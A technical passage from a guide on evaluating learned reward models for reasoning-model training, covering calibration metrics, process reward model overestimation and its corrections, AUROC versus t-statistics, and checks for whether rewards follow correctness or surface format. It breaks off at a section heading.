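A second ablation varied the clipping of extreme scores, this time with Llama3.2-3B as the policy. ECE ranged from 12% to 21% and pass@1 from 52% to 58%. ECE was lowest without clipping. This would make sense if the critic's confident scores are often right, because clipping log odds to between −1 and +1 limits the probabilities to between 0.27 and 0.73. Traces that are right 95% of the time could then score no higher than 0.73. Clipping may still stabilize training by preventing one extreme score from dominating a group's average and standard deviation.

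Fanconi and colleagues don't state how they turned rewards into probabilities for these ECE values or how many bins they used. Applying σ would suit sparse scores but not averaged dense ones, and another conversion could give quite different ECE values. The AUROC figures are safer to rely on because any conversion that preserves the order of the scores leaves them unchanged.

### Other meanings of "calibrated"

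Papers on reward models also use "calibration" more loosely. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Fanconi and colleagues called their reward "calibrated to correctness" because correct traces scored higher on average and the reward helped to pick better answers. Both findings would still hold if 5 were added to every reward, but the rewards would no longer match success rates. The findings therefore show that the reward separates correct traces from incorrect ones, which is arguably more useful for GRPO, but not that it is calibrated in the statistical sense. In the revised version, they say that clipping and replay buffers improve the reward's calibration, although ECE was lowest without clipping in their ablation.

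Elsewhere, calibrating a reward means removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. Qiao and colleagues use "belief calibration" to mean correcting overestimates of success. Their PRM averages 20 predictions for each partial solution, and the correction gives more weight to the lower ones. This can only lower the score, so it would make the estimates worse for a PRM that already underestimates success. They separately check whether the corrected scores match success rates, using ECE and the Brier score.

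Calibration can also refer to the policy's confidence in its own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a policy to state a confidence q after each answer, with the reward

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward here comes from a checker, so there is no learned score to calibrate. If the policy's answer is right with probability p and it honestly states q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the policy gains nothing by giving worse answers that are easier to be sure about. The logarithmic penalty common in classifier training would lack this safeguard. A certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, while an honest coin flip would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

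Damani and colleagues tested this on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs removed. A policy trained only on correctness was right 63.0% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A constant confidence of 100% would produce the same values. Training with the extra term cut ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 62.1%.

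Their comparison also included a separate classifier, trained with cross-entropy on the correctness of the first policy's answers. This classifier is much closer to a learned reward. It reached an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. The average probability that the first policy gave to the tokens of its answer ranked answers better than either, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. The policy had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so the probabilities were high when it wrote the answer out, whether the answer was right or wrong.

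## Why step-by-step reward models overestimate success, and how they are corrected

Process reward model (PRM) scores are often too high when read as probabilities of success. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which policy continues the solution, so Park and colleagues define it for a prefix and a policy together. A PRM takes only the problem and the prefix as input, so its score can't be right for both a strong policy and a weak one.

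The conflict is easiest to measure before the policy has written anything. Park and colleagues tested six policies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and their success rates ranged from 22.6% to 79.9%. Given only the question, a PRM produces the same score for all six. ECE is at least as large as the gap between the average score and the average success rate, so it must be about 0.29 or more for at least one of the policies, whatever the average score is. Once the policy has written some text, its style may indicate how strong the policy is, but a PRM will use this only if it learned to in training.

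This explains why the scores can't suit every policy, but not why they are usually too high. Qiao and colleagues point out that developers often get training labels from a strong policy and then use the PRM with a weaker one. Let r be the PRM's score, q₁ the success probability under the policy that produced the labels, and q₂ the success probability under the policy in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

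If r = 0.85, q₁ = 0.80 and q₂ = 0.30, the score is 0.55 too high. Better training could remove the 0.05 gap between r and q₁, but the 0.50 gap between q₁ and q₂ would remain. Qiao and colleagues saw this shift in a PRM for problems with images. Its errors centred on zero on new problems of a familiar kind, but when a small two-billion-parameter model continued the prefixes, its scores were too high on average, even on familiar geometry problems.

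The labeling rule can add to the overestimate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses the term hard labels for labels that are 1 if any continuation succeeds, a rule that overstates the chance of success. Other PRMs are trained to judge whether the steps so far are correct, so they should score a correct opening step highly even if the policy rarely solves the problem. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most errors in sampled step labels to the limits of the model that completes the solutions. A score meant to predict success should reflect those limits if the same policy will be used later, even though they make the labels less reliable for judging steps.

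### Estimating the true success rate

A prefix's true success probability p can't be observed directly, and the usual estimate, k successes out of n sampled continuations, is noisy. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which at p = 0.5 is 0.18 for 8 continuations and 0.125 for 16. At p = 0.1, all 8 continuations fail 43% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. This noise affects ECE less than the Brier score, because errors in the estimates partly cancel within a bin that holds many prefixes.

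The noise also gets into training, since most PRMs learn to predict k/n. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, argue that a PRM may overfit to it. Their BetaPRM predicts a Beta distribution over the success probability, described by its mean μ and a concentration κ that is larger when the distribution is narrower. The main part of the loss is

loss = −log P(k successes in n continuations, given μ and κ)

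Suppose 12 of 16 continuations succeed. A prediction tightly concentrated at 0.75 gives this count a probability of 0.23, and one tightly concentrated at 0.5 gives it 0.03. A prediction spread evenly from 0 to 1 also has a mean of 0.5, but gives it 0.06. BetaPRM's loss is therefore lower when a wrong prediction is uncertain than when it is confident.

When Li and colleagues used BetaPRM to choose among 16 answers, it beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the base model. The selection rule also penalized uncertain steps. But BetaPRM doesn't correct for a change of policy, and in a later comparison by Qiao and colleagues, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286, against 0.257 for an ordinary PRM.

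### How large the overestimates are

Park and colleagues measured the problem in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they chose because it did best among small open PRMs on a benchmark of step-level errors. The six policies had between one and eight billion parameters, and two of them, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The test problems were MATH500 and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For each one, each policy wrote eight traces and then completed every prefix of each trace eight times. The "after" columns show ECE after a correction that Park and colleagues learned from 500 other problems in the MATH dataset.

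| Policy | Solves MATH500 | ECE before | ECE after | Solves AIME | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
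| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the error was overestimation, which Park and colleagues report grows as policies get weaker and problems get harder. The MATH500 column fits this fairly well, but on AIME the error was smallest for the weakest policy and largest for the strongest. One possible reason is that even a poorly calibrated PRM gives low scores to the small Llama model's attempts at AIME problems, but overrates the R1 models' attempts because their reasoning is plausible even when the answer is wrong.

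### Why a simple conversion fails, and what quantile regression adds

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning all adjust a score using only the score itself. Suppose the PRM gives 0.9 both to a prefix on an easy problem, where the policy succeeds 85% of the time, and to a prefix on an AIME problem, where it succeeds 10% of the time. Each method must give both prefixes the same new score. If the developer fitted the method on easier problems, that score will be near 0.85, and the AIME prefix will remain badly overestimated. Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak policies, for which the PRM's scores were too high nearly everywhere, but typically failed on AIME.

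Their alternative retrains a small part of the PRM for each policy, so that the correction can draw on everything in the problem and prefix, including the type of question and how far the solution has got. The PRM then gives three outputs instead of one: estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile is a value that the true probability should fall below only 10% of the time. For the quantile at level β, with prediction r and sampled success rate p̃, the loss is

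loss = β × max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p̃)

At β = 0.1, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The average loss is lowest when r is the 10% quantile, with 10% of the success rates below it. If the PRM can't distinguish between prefixes in a group where half have a success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, the 10% quantile is 0.2 and the 90% quantile is 0.8. An ordinary cross-entropy loss would lead the PRM to predict 0.5 for all of them, which is the group's average but not the success rate of any prefix in it.

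Sampling noise also affects these quantiles. Even if a PRM could identify a prefix's success probability as exactly 0.5, the success rates sampled from eight continuations would vary, and their 10% quantile would be 0.25. The lower quantile is therefore a more conservative estimate than its name suggests. When the true probability is below about 8%, most sets of eight continuations contain no success, so the ideal median prediction is zero. The ECE values in the table use median predictions, which helps to explain how the correction could do so well on AIME, where most policies succeed less than 10% of the time.

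### Setting a sampling budget

Park and colleagues wanted calibrated scores mainly to decide how many answers to sample for each problem. Their formula is the one given earlier for a 99% chance of at least one success, with any target probability C in place of 99%. All N independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and keeping this to at most 1 − C requires

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

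To have a 99% chance of at least one correct answer (C = 0.99), a developer needs 44 samples if each has a 10% chance of being correct (p = 0.1), but only 2 if p = 0.9. If the PRM estimates p as 0.9 when it is actually 0.1, the developer draws 2 samples, and the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

The experiment went about as badly as this example suggests. The PRM scored the bare question, the formula set the budget up to a maximum of 64 samples, and the PRM then picked the best answer. With uncalibrated scores, the average budget on MATH500 was 1.04 samples. The formula allows a single sample only when the score is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have scored at least 96% of the questions that high, including many that the smaller policies almost never solve. With one sample there is nothing to choose between, and accuracy fell back to that of a single attempt:

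| Policy and problems | One attempt | Best of 64 | Adaptive, uncalibrated | Adaptive, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% (41 samples) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% (20 samples) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% (62 samples) |

The calibrated budgets used the 10% quantile as p. On MATH500 they kept nearly all of the benefit of 64 samples, with about a third of the sampling budget for R1-Qwen-7B. Problems in the easiest of the five difficulty levels received about a quarter as many samples as those in the hardest. On AIME the method saved almost nothing, which is reasonable for problems this hard, but accuracy was well below the fixed budget's. The 26.7% figure represents only 16 of 60 problems, so luck may account for part of the gap.

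Park and colleagues also prove that if the true probability falls below the predicted quantile in at most a fraction β of cases, this procedure's chance of success is at least C × (1 − β), or 89% with their settings. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a reward model that always identifies a correct answer, and test problems drawn from the same source as the held-out problems used to adjust the quantiles. AIME problems don't meet the last condition when the quantiles are adjusted on MATH problems.

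### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression requires choosing the quantile levels before training, and it learns each quantile separately, so the predicted 20% quantile can fall below the 10% quantile. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) avoid both problems with optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while minimizing a chosen measure of total distance. When the values are single numbers and the measure is squared distance, the best plan preserves order, so the lowest value goes to the lowest, the next to the next, and so on.

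Ma and colleagues learn such a map from the PRM's scores to sampled success rates, and let it vary with the PRM's hidden state, the internal representation it computes from the problem and prefix. The map is the slope of a function computed by a neural network and constrained to be convex. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so higher quantiles can't fall below lower ones. A developer can compute any quantile without retraining.

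Using the whole distribution of p instead of only its mean also changes how many samples to draw. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Its mean is 0.5, so the earlier formula gives 7 samples. But 7 is too few if p is 0.1, and the average chance of success is only 76%. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the quantiles and choose the smallest N for which this average reaches C. In the example, N is 38.

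With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, optimal transport reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH problems and 52% on AIME, while Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression reduced it by 47% and 25%. This doesn't show that optimal transport beats the method of Park and colleagues, because the baseline was a single linear layer on top of a PRM with fixed parameters, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted parameters inside the PRM. The MATH figures also include problems that Ma and colleagues had used to fit the corrections. The uncorrected ECE differs between the two papers as well: for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, it is 0.77 in one and 0.51 in the other. Optimal transport reduced it to 0.42, which is still too inaccurate to set a budget with much confidence.

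The method made calibration worse with another PRM, Math-Shepherd, increasing ECE on AIME by 48% on average. For R1-Qwen-7B, ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and nearly all of the squared error after the correction came from overestimates. Ma and colleagues explain that a correction depends on the quality of the PRM's ranking and is sensitive to a change in the problems. The change in problems looks like the larger factor here, because quantile regression, fitted on the same MATH data, also made Math-Shepherd's calibration on AIME worse, by 56%. The R1 policies solve most MATH problems, and both corrections may have carried the resulting high estimates over to problems the policies rarely solve. A developer should therefore test a correction on problems as hard as those it will be used on.

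### The Bayesian-belief PRM

BayesianPRM, which Qiao and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to reduce both parts of the error in their decomposition. It averages 20 predictions from small output layers, or heads, on one shared language model, and sets their weights in two stages.

1. Heads that better explain the sampled counts get more weight. If head m predicts r_m, its weight is proportional to P(k successes in n, given r_m)^(1/β₁). There are no counts for a new prefix, so a small network learns to predict the weights from a fifth of the training data, which the heads never saw.
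2. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−r_m/β₂), which favours heads with lower predictions, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Setting β₁ = 1 would give the ordinary Bayesian update. Qiao and colleagues use 0.05, which raises the likelihood to the 20th power and concentrates the weight on far fewer heads. They also set β₂ to 0.05, so if three equally reliable heads predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the second stage lowers their average from 0.80 to 0.71. If all three predict 0.9, the score stays at 0.9 whatever the true value is, so the correction for a weaker policy works only where the heads disagree.

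On four sets of questions about images, BayesianPRM reduced average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186. When Qiao and colleagues fitted the weights on labels from the policy they were testing, average ECE fell to 0.126, compared with 0.187 for quantile regression with the same labels. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning all gave values between 0.28 and 0.30. The improvement from 0.186 to 0.126 suggests that labels from the tested policy are useful even with a method designed to work without them.

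The gains in choosing answers were smaller. A single attempt was right 51.8% of the time on average. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised this to 55.0% with an ordinary PRM, 55.4% with a plain average of the 20 heads, and 56.5% with BayesianPRM. Taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model, gave 54.3%. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that β₂ must be set by hand and that the best value varies with the dataset and policy.

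### Which uses need calibration

Park and colleagues acknowledge that ranking complete or partial solutions doesn't require calibration, since any conversion that preserves order selects the same candidates. So in their experiments they used calibrated scores to set the number of samples and the original scores to pick the answer, as did Ma and colleagues. Park and colleagues say calibrated probabilities are also needed for monitoring a model's output as it writes and for deciding when to backtrack or answer "I don't know". For those decisions, a rule such as "stop below 0.2" means little if a score of 0.9 can accompany a success rate of 0.1.

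Temperature scaling preserves the order of individual step scores, but it can change the order of traces when a trace's score is the average of its step scores, as in BayesianPRM. For example, a trace with step scores of 0.99 and 0.50 averages 0.745, slightly below a trace with two scores of 0.75. Scaling with T = 2 changes the averages to 0.70 and 0.63, so the first trace now scores higher. In GRPO, calibrating a PRM's step scores before averaging them can therefore change which traces the update favours. Scoring each trace by its lowest step score avoids this, because temperature scaling can't change which trace has the higher minimum.

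Park, Ma, Qiao and their colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected scores, so their gains are in answer selection and budget size. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, note that the calibrated PRMs they know of have been used only at inference. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on a different kind of calibrated reward, a large language model's estimate of the probability that a finished answer is correct. They fitted the calibration on 1,024 labeled responses from other models and then left it fixed. They also used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward differences affected the update.

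Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% from training on known answers, while random rewards added only 0.65 points. The comparison didn't include the same judge without calibration, so we can't tell how much calibration contributed. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the scores again overestimated success, averaging 0.28 when the true success rate was 0.17. That run reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for training on known answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

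## Comparing the rewards of correct and incorrect traces

GRPO reinforces traces that score above their group's average, so a developer needs to know whether correct traces tend to score higher than incorrect ones, and by how much. The simplest way to check is to plot one histogram of rewards for correct traces and another for incorrect traces.

### Making the plot

The developer can reuse the scored and labeled traces from a calibration check and draw two histograms on the same axis, one for the correct traces and one for the incorrect ones. Each bar should show a share of its class instead of a count. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the incorrect traces would be hard to see in a plot of counts.

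The histogram should show the score that training will use, after any clipping or averaging, because its shape depends on the scale. For example, the sigmoid σ maps log odds of 3 and 6 to 0.95 and 0.998, which would probably fall in the same bar even though the log odds are far apart.

If the reward model scores every token, the developer also needs a rule for reducing each trace to one number. *Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the score at the last token with the average over the trace. At each token, its reward model uses a ten-number summary of the internal state of Open-Reasoner-7B, a reasoning model, to estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. Correct traces generally scored higher than incorrect ones on both measures. The gaps were widest on three sets of competition problems (AMC23 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME) and smaller on graduate-level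 science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and inequality problems (IneqMath).

The wide gaps are based on very few correct traces. The model wrote one trace per problem, and without help it solved only 5 of the 30 AIME problems in each year. Traces were also limited to 4,000 tokens, so a low score at the last token may sometimes mean only that the model reached the limit before answering. The average score is less affected by this, but it includes early tokens, when the trace could still turn out correct or incorrect.

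Li and colleagues used the reward to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text. Accuracy rose most on IneqMath, from 46% to 60%, even though the reward gap there was small. The mismatch may have arisen because the steering scored each token's state separately, while the reward model was trained on whole sequences.

*DualSpec* (2026) plots both the mean and the 25th percentile of the step scores for agents that carry out research tasks. The 25th percentile gives more weight to the weakest steps. Correct runs scored higher on both.

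### What to look for

The histograms for correct and incorrect traces overlap somewhat for almost every reward. Where they overlap, a trace's score gives little information about whether it is correct. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports heavy overlap for a reward model on GSM8K, where many correct responses scored below incorrect responses to the same problem.

The spread of scores among correct traces also matters. If correct traces for one problem have very different scores, GRPO pushes the policy away from the low-scoring ones, as it did with the terse bakery solution. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests this with questions that have several right answers. Part of a reward model's score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring right answers.

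A small second peak of incorrect traces at high scores is more worrying than broad overlap. It suggests the reward model consistently misses one kind of mistake, such as wrong arithmetic in a tidy layout, which training would strongly reinforce. The developer should read the traces in the peak and look for what they have in common.

Scoring those traces with a different reward model can also help. *DuaShepherd* (2025) used one PRM trained on sampled continuations and another trained on human step labels to pick solutions to MATH500 problems. Many of the wrong solutions that one PRM picked scored near zero on the other. Wrong answers don't always cluster at high scores. In *UniScale* (2026), which plots a verifier's scores for 105,840 samples, they were spread out.

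Scores clustered at the upper or lower limit usually come from clipping or from a σ output close to 0 or 1. Suppose 12 of the 16 traces for a problem sit at the upper limit, and three of those 12 are wrong. GRPO then reinforces the three wrong traces as strongly as the nine right ones.

Coarse scales also produce ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) asked a language model to mark two attempts at a programming task from 1 to 5, and it often gave both the same mark. Averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, removed the ties. With this average, the correct attempt scored higher in 69 of 100 repetitions on the 5-point scale and 77 of 100 on a 20-point scale. The incorrect attempt scored higher in all the other runs, so breaking ties can also produce wrong rankings.

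Long tails cause trouble because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the last reward is −20 instead, the advantages become +0.65, +0.54, +0.54 and −1.73, and the difference between the best trace and the two middle ones shrinks from 1.41 to 0.11. Clipping prevents this but creates more ties. A long upper tail can become a larger problem if training moves the policy towards it.

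### Turning the picture into numbers

The difference between the two average rewards depends on the scale, so it is hard to interpret alone. Dividing by the typical spread within each class gives a standardized effect size, known as Cohen's d:

d = (mean reward of correct traces − mean reward of incorrect traces) / pooled standard deviation

An effect size of d = 1 means the average rewards of correct and incorrect traces are one standard deviation apart. The effect size is sensitive to long tails, and it changes if the developer converts rewards from log odds to probabilities.

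AUROC avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the scores. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) gives the usual definition, which counts ties as half:

AUROC = P(correct trace scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

In the bakery example, the correct traces scored 0.9 and 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.8 and 0.3. The correct trace scores higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

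The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Each point on the ROC curve comes from accepting every trace that scores at or above a threshold. The curve plots the share of correct traces accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of incorrect traces accepted (the false positive rate) as the threshold falls. For the bakery traces, a threshold of 0.9 accepts half the correct traces and none of the incorrect ones. Lowering it to 0.8 adds half the incorrect traces, lowering it to 0.6 adds the other half of the correct traces, and lowering it to 0.3 accepts everything. The area under the resulting curve is 0.75.

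Published AUROC values are often between 0.7 and 0.9. *UniScale* reports 0.81 for its verifier. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tests a reward based on a teacher model's judgement of whether a response passes a kind of Turing test. The reward's AUROC ranged from 0.72 on common-sense questions to 0.88 on database queries. Asking the same teacher directly whether the response was correct gave 0.80 and 0.87.

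AUROC also depends on which model wrote the traces. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model judged 104,160 answers to competition mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.88 on answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but 0.74 on answers by Qwen models. The overall figure would mislead a developer using this judge to train a Qwen policy.

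### Why a large t-statistic is weak evidence

Papers sometimes report separation with a t-test, which measures how confidently we can rule out equal average rewards. With n traces in each class,

t = d × √(n/2)

The t-statistic therefore grows with the sample size even if the histograms stay the same. If the rewards in each class follow normal distributions with equal variance, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the following values:

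| Effect size d | AUROC | t with 100 traces per class | t with 10,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.54 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 7 | 71 |
| 1.42 | 0.84 | 10 | 100 |

A t-statistic of 10 can come from a reward that is barely better than guessing or from one that separates correct and incorrect traces well. With thousands of traces, almost any reward that is even slightly related to correctness will show a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

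The t-test also assumes that traces are independent. In the extreme case considered earlier for ECE, where all 16 traces for each problem share one score and one label, t would be four times too large. Reporting d or AUROC, with error bars from resampling whole problems, avoids both difficulties.

### The R-AIRL distributions

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Fanconi and colleagues plotted the discounted average reward over each trace's answer tokens. Correct and incorrect traces separated clearly for the two Llama policies, and more clearly for Llama3.1-8B when the critic had trained on corrupted traces. For the two Qwen2.5 policies, the averages differed significantly, but the histograms overlapped more.

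They also tested the rewards by reranking, which means sampling several traces for a problem and keeping those with the highest rewards. With 16 traces per problem, reranking beat a random choice for the Llama policies but gave no significant improvement for Qwen2.5. Fanconi and colleagues suggest this was because of the greater overlap and because the Qwen policies were already highly accurate, which left less to gain.

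The second reason fits Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 71% of problems in one attempt, but not Qwen2.5-3B. The smaller model solved 51% in one attempt and 87% within ten, almost the same as Llama3.1-8B's 49% and 88%, so overlap is the better explanation for it.

The revised paper reports much better results. Choosing the highest-reward trace out of 16 was more accurate than choosing one at random in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and critic, by up to 17.4 percentage points. But random choice is a weak baseline, and on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, taking the most common of the 16 answers beat choosing the highest-reward trace in 13 of 18 combinations. Weighting each trace's vote by its reward beat the plain vote in 15 of 18, so the rewards contained information that the plain vote lacked.

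The revised paper also reports a t of 87.43 for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, with a critic that scores traces at intervals. The critic's AUROC was 84.2%, which corresponds to d = 1.42 under the normal assumption. At that d, a t of 87 requires about 7,600 traces per class. The same histograms with 100 traces per class would have given a t of 10.

Despite this separation, choosing the best of 16 traces with the interval critic raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 53.9%. (The reranking table labels the model Qwen2.5-4B, apparently a typo for Qwen3-4B.) The sparse critic, which scores only the finished trace, had a similar AUROC of 86.8% but raised accuracy by 8.7 points. These AUROC values pool traces from many problems, so they may partly reflect separation between easy and hard problems, as with the difficulty-based reward described earlier. This may partly explain why the two critics had similar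 AUROCs but different gains in accuracy.

### Why reranking depends on the top of the ROC curve

AUROC can also mislead for a single problem, because reranking uses only the highest-scoring trace. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived the exact relationship. Let π be the policy's success rate on the problem, F the false positive rate at some threshold, and T(F) the true positive rate there. If the scores have no ties, the accuracy of the best of N traces is

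accuracy = 1 − N(1 − π) ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, for F from 0 to 1

where ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F))

Here ψ(F) is the chance that a random trace scores below the threshold. An incorrect trace at that threshold ranks first only if the other N − 1 traces all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). The integral averages this probability over all incorrect traces.

With two traces, the formula reduces to π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC, so the result depends only on AUROC and the policy's success rate. As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) approaches zero except near F = 0, where the threshold is so high that it accepts hardly any incorrect traces. The result then depends on the start of the ROC curve.

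Three invented rewards show how large the effect can be. The policy solves the problem half the time.

- Clean top: 40% of correct traces score above every incorrect one, and the rest of both classes are mixed at random.
- Clean bottom: 40% of incorrect traces score below every correct one, and the rest are mixed at random.
- Second peak: 10% of incorrect traces score above every correct one, and the other 90% score below every correct one.

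| Reward | AUROC | Best of 2 | Best of 16 | Limit for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean top | 0.70 | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| Clean bottom | 0.70 | 60% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Second peak | 0.90 | 70% | 44% | 0% |

The reward with a second peak has the highest AUROC of the three and is the best at picking a correct trace from two. When picking from 16, it does worse than a random choice, because the 16 usually include at least one of the highly rewarded incorrect traces. Dorner and colleagues prove that more samples can reduce accuracy only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold falls. A second peak of incorrect traces at the highest rewards makes the curve non-concave.

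They also prove that accuracy at small N doesn't determine the limit, which could be anything from zero to perfect. Their experiments show a milder version of this. On one GSM8K question, several verifier models produced almost the same accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers with few samples but not with more.

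The R-AIRL results for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro fit this pattern. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from choosing the highest-reward trace instead of a random one:

| Critic | AUROC | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 68.7% | +2.8 | +2.0 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Interval | 70.8% | +3.7 | +4.0 | +4.1 | +4.4 |
| Dense | 60.2% | +2.0 | +3.0 | +3.7 | +3.2 |

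With two traces, critics with higher AUROC give larger gains. With 16, the dense critic is well ahead of the sparse one, even though it has the lower AUROC. The sparse critic's steady decline suggests that it gives some wrong traces its highest scores. Weighted voting with the same critic gained 8.3 points, probably because many traces that agree on the right answer outweigh a few wrong ones with high rewards. The differences are only a few points, so some of them may be due to sampling noise.

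False positives also set the limit when a critic simply accepts or rejects traces. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a procedure that samples N traces and picks one of the accepted ones at random. If the critic accepts correct traces at rate τ and incorrect ones at rate f, the chance of success for large N approaches

τπ / (τπ + f(1 − π))

On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, a critic that accepts 90% of correct traces (τ = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05) can reach an accuracy of at most 67%. Accepting every correct trace would raise this limit only to 69%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise it to 91%. With few samples, false positives hardly matter, because most failures happen when none of the sampled traces is correct.

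The same limit applies to an idealized form of training. Dorner and colleagues consider a policy that maximizes an accept-or-reject reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy produces only accepted traces, in the same relative proportions as the original policy. In the example, that policy would be right 67% of the time and earn the full reward every time. A real GRPO run stops well short of this optimum, but the closer it gets, the more its result depends on which traces the reward model scores highest.

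## Testing whether the reward follows correctness or format and length

A learned reward can score correct traces higher than incorrect ones without detecting any mistakes. If the policy's correct traces also tend to be tidier, a reward for tidiness alone would score them higher, and training would then push the policy towards tidy traces whether or not they are correct. To find out what a reward responds to, a developer can measure its correlation with correctness and with surface features, then edit traces to change one property at a time.

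### Correlation with a yes/no label

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. When one of them is a label of 1 or 0, the formula reduces to

r = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean reward of correct traces − mean reward of incorrect traces) / standard deviation of all rewards

where p is the share of correct traces. In the bakery example, correct traces average 0.75 and incorrect ones 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.229 and p is 0.5, so r = 0.44. The same formula works for any yes/no feature. Traces 1 and 3 have a tidy layout and average 0.85, while the other two average 0.45, so the correlation with tidiness is 0.87. This reward follows layout twice as closely as correctness.

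A correlation matrix shows the correlation between every pair of quantities, such as the reward, correctness, the use of required tags, whether the answer is an integer, and length. The reward's row shows how strongly the reward correlates with correctness and with each surface feature, and the row for correctness shows which surface features correlate with correctness itself.

Correlations shrink when nearly all traces have the same label. With an effect size of d = 1, the correlation between reward and correctness is 0.45 when the policy is right half the time but 0.29 when it is right 90% of the time. Even a severe format penalty can therefore produce a small correlation. If a policy uses the required tags in 99% of its traces, and omitting them lowers the reward by two standard deviations, the correlation between reward and tag use is only 0.20.

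### Partial correlation

Some surface features go with correctness for good reasons. The answers in GSM8K are whole numbers, so a trace that ends in a fraction must be wrong, and even a perfect reward would correlate with integer answers. Partial correlation allows for this. With R for the reward, C for correctness and F for the feature,

r(R, C given F) = (r_RC − r_RF × r_CF) / √((1 − r_RF²)(1 − r_CF²))

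The partial correlation between reward and correctness is the correlation that remains after subtracting the best straight-line prediction of each from a feature such as length. Swapping correctness and the feature gives the reward's remaining correlation with the feature. The method removes only straight-line effects, and only for features the developer has measured.

### The October 2025 matrices

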